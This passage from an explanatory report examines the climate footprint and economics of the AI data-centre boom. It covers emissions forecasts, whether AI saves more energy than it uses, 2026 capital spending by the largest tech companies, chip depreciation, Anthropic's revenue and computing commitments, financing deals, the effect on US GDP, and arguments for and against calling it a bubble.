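The IEA's projection of 350 million tonnes in 2035 depends on cleaner grids. Its Base Case has data centres using about 1,200 TWh that year, which works out to roughly 290 grams per kilowatt-hour, compared with about 360 now. If grids got no cleaner, the same electricity would emit about 430 million tonnes. BloombergNEF's forecast of 2,354 TWh would mean nearly 690 million tonnes even on the cleaner grids. The IEA's figure also appears to cover only electricity. Judging by Google's accounts, manufacturing can add more than half as much again while companies are building quickly.

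Data centres are therefore a small part of the climate problem, and would remain so even if these higher estimates proved correct. Google's accounts still matter because its emissions are rising when its own plan requires them to fall.

### Can AI save more energy than it uses?

The IEA's figure for the energy AI could save by 2035 is 13 exajoules, about 3% of what the world's consumers use. In the Base Case, data centres use 1,200 TWh of electricity, or 4.3 exajoules, so AI would have to deliver a third of those savings to offset it. On BloombergNEF's forecast, it would have to deliver about two-thirds.

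Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that use of these solutions is spreading more slowly than data centres are growing. Energy companies told the IEA that their biggest obstacle to adoption is a shortage of digital skills. Their data are often scattered, and they worry about privacy and cyberattacks. Policies that open up electricity data cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption.

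For several years Google claimed that AI could cut the world's emissions by 5% to 10% by 2030, and used the claim in policy recommendations to the European Union. Joshi and a group of campaigners traced it to a consulting firm's rough guess, which was not based on any study. Google dropped the claim after they published their findings in February 2026.

Second, they object that companies lump different technologies together under the name "AI". Joshi compares this to justifying private jets because the seller also sells bicycles. Forecasting a wind farm's output takes little computing and doesn't require a gigawatt data centre.

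Google's newest claim is open to the same objection. Google estimates that nine of its products helped other people avoid 41 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, about three times its own emissions. The nine include Nest thermostats, fuel-efficient routes in Google Maps, tools for planning solar panels, and Waymo's driverless cars. None of them is a chatbot, so the savings would probably have been much the same without most of the growth in language models. The estimate also depends on guesses about what drivers and households would have done otherwise. The ratio is about three only with the narrowest total of Google's own emissions, and it falls to 1.3 with the location-based total of 31.2 million tonnes.

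The critics' case also has limits, because an estimate based on today's uses would miss later benefits. Language models may yet help engineers design better materials or write the software that runs a factory efficiently. The IEA calls AI a tool for cutting emissions but "not a silver bullet". Google's accounts already include the emissions of its data centres, but any such savings would appear in the accounts of the factories and households that used less energy.

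## The capital spending of 2026 and whether it can pay

By Google's market-based accounts, making its new servers and buildings emits more carbon than generating the electricity that runs them. The servers and buildings also cost far more than the electricity. Companies call spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings capital expenditure.

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks how their plans have grown during the year:

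| Company | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | at least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Not all of it pays for AI. Amazon, for example, also builds warehouses, and its cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion it spent that quarter. The companies expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the total could reach $1 trillion.

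They have also signed contracts for years ahead. At the end of September, Alphabet had promised $924 billion in future purchases and another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not started. In October, Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in commitments for the four companies and Oracle, as The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). That total includes energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items, so it is not a forecast of construction.

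The IEA expects data centres worldwide to need $3.9 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030. The four companies alone would spend almost as much if they repeated their 2026 plans for five years. The IEA's estimate, made in April, now looks low. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of finance at Columbia University, projects $10.3 trillion for 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of American GDP a year, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026).

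### What one gigawatt costs

A 1 GW data centre costs about $45 billion at the IEA's estimate of $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. Other estimates are similar. Slides from Columbia Business School put a 200 MW site at $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt, and *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives a range of $35 billion to $60 billion.

In the Columbia estimate, computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost. The table applies that share to the $45 billion site. It assumes that the equipment lasts five years and the building 20, and that the site draws 1 GW all year at $60 per megawatt-hour, the low price that some large industrial customers pay in Texas.

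| | Total cost | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $30 billion | $6 billion |
| Building and power equipment | $15 billion | $0.75 billion |
| Electricity | | $0.53 billion |
| Total | | $7.3 billion |

Electricity is about 7% of the yearly cost. This simple division leaves out the return that lenders and shareholders expect on their money. Epoch AI includes it in a more detailed model, along with staff, maintenance and taxes, and estimates that a site with 1 GW of computers costs about $8.5 billion a year. The model assumes a higher electricity price, 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, and computers that draw 71% of their maximum power on average. Electricity then costs about $590 million a year, again 7% of the total.

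Electricity can still limit how fast companies open new sites, because chips earn nothing without it. Equipment that costs $6 billion a year loses $500 million each month it sits idle, almost as much as a year of grid electricity costs. On-site gas power at $200 per megawatt-hour would add $1.2 billion a year, less than the cost of three idle months.

*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) includes the money lost on idle chips in the cost of electricity. In one of its cases, a kilowatt-hour costs about $0.62 if an idle chip loses $1 an hour, and $1.85 if it loses $4. Both are many times what a factory pays for grid power. For a site with 500,000 chips powered by natural gas, the cost is about $0.14 per kilowatt-hour.

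Delays already affect spending. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering data centre capacity.

### How long a chip stays useful

Companies pay for a chip when they buy it but spread the cost in their accounts over the years they expect to use it, a practice called depreciation. Assuming a longer life reduces the charge each year and raises reported profits, though the cash spent is the same.

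Alphabet assumes its servers last six years. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened the assumed life of its servers to five and a half. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that companies were inflating their profits by lengthening these lives when new chips arrive every two to three years.

For the $45 billion site, the choice matters much more than the price of electricity:

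| Life of the equipment | Equipment, per year | Whole site, per year | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $10 billion | $11.3 billion | 5% |
| 5 years | $6 billion | $7.3 billion | 7% |
| 6 years | $5 billion | $6.3 billion | 8% |

Equipment that lasts three years instead of six adds $5 billion to the site's yearly cost, nearly ten times its electricity bill. Epoch AI's model shows a similar effect, with a yearly cost of $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Cleanview estimates that each megawatt earns $10 million to $12 million a year, which would give this site $10 billion to $12 billion. Before staff, interest and tax, that would leave about $4 billion to $6 billion a year if the equipment lasts six years and roughly nothing if it lasts three.

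The argument for a short useful life is that new chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive. If a new chip produces three times as many tokens for the same cost and the price of a token falls to match, an old chip earns a third of what it did. It still works, but it may never earn back its purchase price.

The argument for a long useful life is that an old chip costs little to run. An NVIDIA H100, a type that went on sale in 2022, uses about 1.3 kW, including its share of the power used by the server and the building. That costs 8 cents an hour at $60 per megawatt-hour. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* assumes a rental price of $2.40 an hour for chips in servers of this kind. Rent would have to fall by more than 90% before it no longer covered the electricity. The owner can also move an old chip to easier work, such as running small models or jobs that nobody is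 waiting for.

But this assumes the owner has power to spare. Where a site cannot get more, an old chip uses power that a new one could use better. The leading chips do up to 40% more arithmetic per watt each year, so after five years a new chip could do about five times as much work with the same electricity. Owners have a reason to scrap chips early when power is short, and to keep old ones running when chips are short. Both are short in 2026, so the rents old chips earn today are a poor guide to what they will earn in 2030.

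Data centre buildings last longer than the chips inside them but depend on those chips for income. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) warns that a data centre's economic life may be shorter than the term of its loans if chips change quickly or demand moves elsewhere.

### What customers pay for AI

The most recent revenue figures for the largest sellers of AI come from different months of 2026:

| Seller | When | Revenue at a yearly rate |
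|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July to September | about $68 billion |
| Microsoft, AI products and services | early 2026 | $37 billion |
| OpenAI | February | more than $25 billion |
| Amazon's cloud, AI services | early 2026 | more than $15 billion |

The Anthropic figure is four times the company's third-quarter revenue of roughly $17 billion, which *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes from CNBC. The Microsoft and Amazon figures are from Still Water's *What if data centers aren’t about AI*, and the OpenAI figure is from Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026). Adding the rows together would count some money twice, because when a programmer pays Anthropic and Anthropic pays Amazon for the chips, both companies record revenue.

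Still Water compares these figures with each company's yearly spending on data centres and finds that most recover only about 10% of it from AI. The comparison exaggerates a real gap, because it sets one year of sales against assets that will last for several. Suppose the four companies spend $740 billion in 2026 and divide it as Alphabet divided its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure, with 65% going on servers and networks and the rest on data centres. If the equipment lasts six years and the buildings last 20, that year's purchases cost about $93 billion a year when spread over their lifetimes. If the equipment lasts three years, they cost about $173 billion a year. The companies' revenue has to cover this, along with electricity, staff and the cost of what they bought in other years. They also use some of the equipment for search, advertising and ordinary cloud services,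 which already make money.

The prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing gives the clearest evidence of whether selling AI covers its costs. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), the company had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing. That is about $2 of revenue for each dollar of computing, up from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025. Anthropic lost about $80 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly because of an accounting charge caused by its own rising value. Without that charge and some other non-cash costs, it made an operating profit of $1.6 billion, a margin of 10%.

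Quarter-on-quarter revenue growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, from 132% in the first and 144% in the second. Growth of 47% would still be extraordinary in almost any other industry. But Epoch AI's estimate of nearly $10 billion in quarterly computing costs would mean only about $1.70 of revenue per dollar spent on computing. Epoch AI may, however, count costs that the prospectus leaves out.

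Falling prices make future revenue hard to predict. If the price of a token falls by two-thirds in a year, a company has to sell three times as many tokens to earn the same amount. So far, customers have bought enough extra tokens to more than offset lower prices, and the big model providers' revenue rose fivefold in 2025. Meta told investors that Muse, its personal agent, takes a lot of computing to run, and that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. That will help Meta's profits only if competitors with the same savings do not cut their prices just as fast.

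### Spending more cash than the business brings in

Free cash flow is the cash a company's business generates minus its capital expenditure. When it is negative, the company has to use savings, borrow or sell shares. In the third quarter of 2026 it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion, partly because it paid a European Commission fine and bought inventory for sales of its own chips.

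Over the previous twelve months, the four companies together still had $62 billion of free cash flow, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Analysts cited in CFi.CN's *AI支出暴增拖累科技巨头自由现金流 2026年或转负* (2026) forecast that the total will fall to minus $64 billion for 2026 and minus $186 billion for 2028. They assume that capital spending will reach about $860 billion in 2026, well above what the companies now plan, so their forecast for this year is probably too pessimistic. They expect cash flow to recover strongly once the new data centres are in full use.

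Borrowing fills part of the gap. The IEA estimates that large AI companies issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025. Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reports that the research firm Arete expects a funding gap of $600 billion.

Separate companies do some of the borrowing. Meta will pay 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Other investors provide the remaining $33 billion or so. Pension funds and property investors increasingly own such projects, according to the Columbia Business School article *Financial risk hiding inside AI boom*, in which Van Nieuwerburgh argues that this arrangement moves risk around without reducing it.

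### Suppliers who back their customers

In 2026, investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips for Anthropic. Epoch AI describes how the deal works:

1. A company set up for this purpose borrows the money, buys the racks of chips as they arrive, and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
2. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the loans.
3. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which makes money when more TPUs go into use, covers part of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt.
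4. The other $4.5 billion has no such guarantee, and its lenders have the last claim on the money.

Lenders charge 8.5% on the debt without a guarantee and 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part. Broadcom's guarantee lowers the rate by at most 2.75 percentage points, because the difference also reflects the order of repayment.

Similar loans, about $15.2 billion for 1.43 GW, help fund the data centres for these chips, and Google guarantees part of the rent. The two sets of loans come to roughly $45 billion per gigawatt, very close to the middle of the IEA's estimated range.

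Suppliers also buy shares in their customers. Amazon and Google both invested in Anthropic and both sell it computing power. Critics call such deals circular. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in a customer and the customer spends all of it on the maker's chips, the chip maker reports $10 billion in sales although no outside buyer has paid anything. The chips may still be useful, but the sale is not evidence of demand until the customer's own customers pay.

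Anthropic has paying customers, so its deals are less worrying than the example. The greater danger is that losses would spread. If demand for Claude fell, Broadcom and Google would lose sales and have to pay out on their guarantees at the same time, probably when other companies were short of customers too.

Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to stop the growth of computing in the near term, because lenders agreed to much of this debt before Anthropic's revenue took off. Anthropic then raised more money through its first public offering, which it priced on 18 November at $83 each for 980 million shares (Anthropic, 2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the $81.3 billion sale was the largest first offering ever.

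### The effect on American GDP

Building data centres has added much less to the American economy than its size suggests. The Harvard economist Jason Furman estimated the effect in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy.

Spending on data centres and the equipment in them runs at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US GDP. Furman looked at the part above its earlier trend, which reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that three-quarters of this extra spending went on imports, mostly computers, which don't count towards GDP. That left about 0.3% of GDP for American producers. In the model, GDP was also about 0.3% higher than it would have been without the boom. Rising share prices also made shareholders richer and more willing to spend. Together, the investment and the shareholders' extra spending raised GDP by about 0.6%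 and cut unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

Furman published a much larger figure a year earlier, but it compared total investment with growth and did not subtract imports. Fortune (2025) reported his calculation that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. He warned at the time that the economy would have grown without AI, because interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have invested more. His new article partly supports this, since private investment outside data centres and their equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

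If the boom ended and the gains in AI share prices disappeared, the model predicts that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, well short of a recession. Furman notes in *What If* that the model handles the financial system poorly and tends to show small effects, so a crash that left lenders with large losses could do more damage than it predicts.

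Furman's estimate also leaves out what AI does for the people who use it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), four Federal Reserve economists found that AI's effect on economy-wide productivity appears small so far, and that most firms use it lightly or not at all. They did most of the work in June 2026, so their findings may miss the effect of newer agents.

### The case that it is a bubble

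AI investment would be a bubble if companies were building far more capacity than customer spending will ever cover. Anthropic shows how this could happen. Its prospectus lists $630 billion of computing contracts, and it cannot cancel about 70% of them, or $441 billion, even if it never uses the capacity. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total commitments higher, at roughly $800 billion. But Anthropic's customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

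If the $441 billion fell due evenly over five years, Anthropic would owe $88 billion a year, more than its current revenue. At its recent rate of growth, its revenue would reach that level within a quarter. But if growth stopped, the $131 billion it had before the share sale and the roughly $79 billion it raised would cover less than two and a half years of payments.

The large cloud companies depend on the same few customers. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had about $2.3 trillion of signed orders by August. OpenAI plans to spend $600 billion on computing through 2030, according to Still Water. If most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts are with these four companies, the two AI developers could account for up to half of the orders that seem to prove demand.

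Sceptics can also point to earlier investment booms. According to estimates in the Columbia Business School slides, telecoms companies spent 0.8% of American GDP a year on their networks between 1996 and 2003, railway building took 2.4% a year between 1865 and 1890, and AI will take 2.8% a year from 2025 to 2032. Many telecoms companies failed after 2000 because they had borrowed to build more fibre than people needed at the time. The fibre stayed in the ground, and internet companies later used it cheaply. Chips lose value much faster than fibre, so a crash in AI would leave less behind, mainly buildings and power connections.

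### The case that demand justifies it

The best evidence against a bubble is that customers want more computing than they can get. Manufacturers sell every accelerator they can make, and analysts expect demand to stay ahead of new capacity for some years. By contrast, much of the fibre-optic cable laid in the 1990s sat unused. Alphabet's cloud revenue grew by 82% in a year. Murugaboopathy and Dogra (2026) wrote for Reuters in July, in *Analysis-AI investment boom puts Big Tech’s free cash flow under pressure*, that the large cloud companies were starting to show returns on their AI spending.

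Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and to reach $1 trillion in yearly revenue within five to ten years. He told investors, "We can fund this plan." Jassy has reason to defend his own spending, but Amazon, like Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, has large profits from other businesses, which most telecoms start-ups of the 1990s lacked.

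Anthropic's revenue was about twice its computing costs in the second quarter, which is evidence against the idea that AI companies lose money on every sale. Its customers pay for agents, and there is no obvious limit to how much useful work agents could do.

The evidence supports the optimists about demand in 2026, but it is a much weaker guide to 2029, when most of the capacity companies have ordered will be running and many of today's chips will be old. The four largest companies could probably survive being wrong about demand, although their shareholders would lose a great deal. Smaller companies that borrow to build data centres are more exposed, as are lenders who rely on one or two tenants. Investors already seem to see this. According to the IEA, by February 2026 shares in smaller cloud companies had lost nearly all the gains they had made between March and October 2025, while those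 of the largest companies had merely stopped rising.

### What would show either side right

The rent on old chips will be one of the earliest signs of whether the spending can pay. If H100s still rent for $1 to $2 an hour in 2028, when the oldest will be about six years old, six years will look like a reasonable useful life. If rents collapse as soon as chips and power become easier to get, companies will have to write down equipment that still has value on their books.

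The ratio of revenue to computing costs at Anthropic and OpenAI matters more than revenue growth. Anthropic now has to publish its results every quarter. If it keeps earning about $2 for each dollar of computing as the contracts it cannot cancel take effect, the spending will look justified. If that figure falls back towards $1, Anthropic will have little left to pay for staff or the next round of chips. Lower prices could cause such a fall as easily as fewer customers could, so it could happen even while people use AI more than ever.

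The optimistic analysts expect cash flow to be negative until 2028 and then recover to above its 2020 to 2024 level. That recovery would show that the spending had paid off only if it came from higher revenue. Free cash flow would also rise if the companies slowed or stopped building, because they would buy fewer chips.
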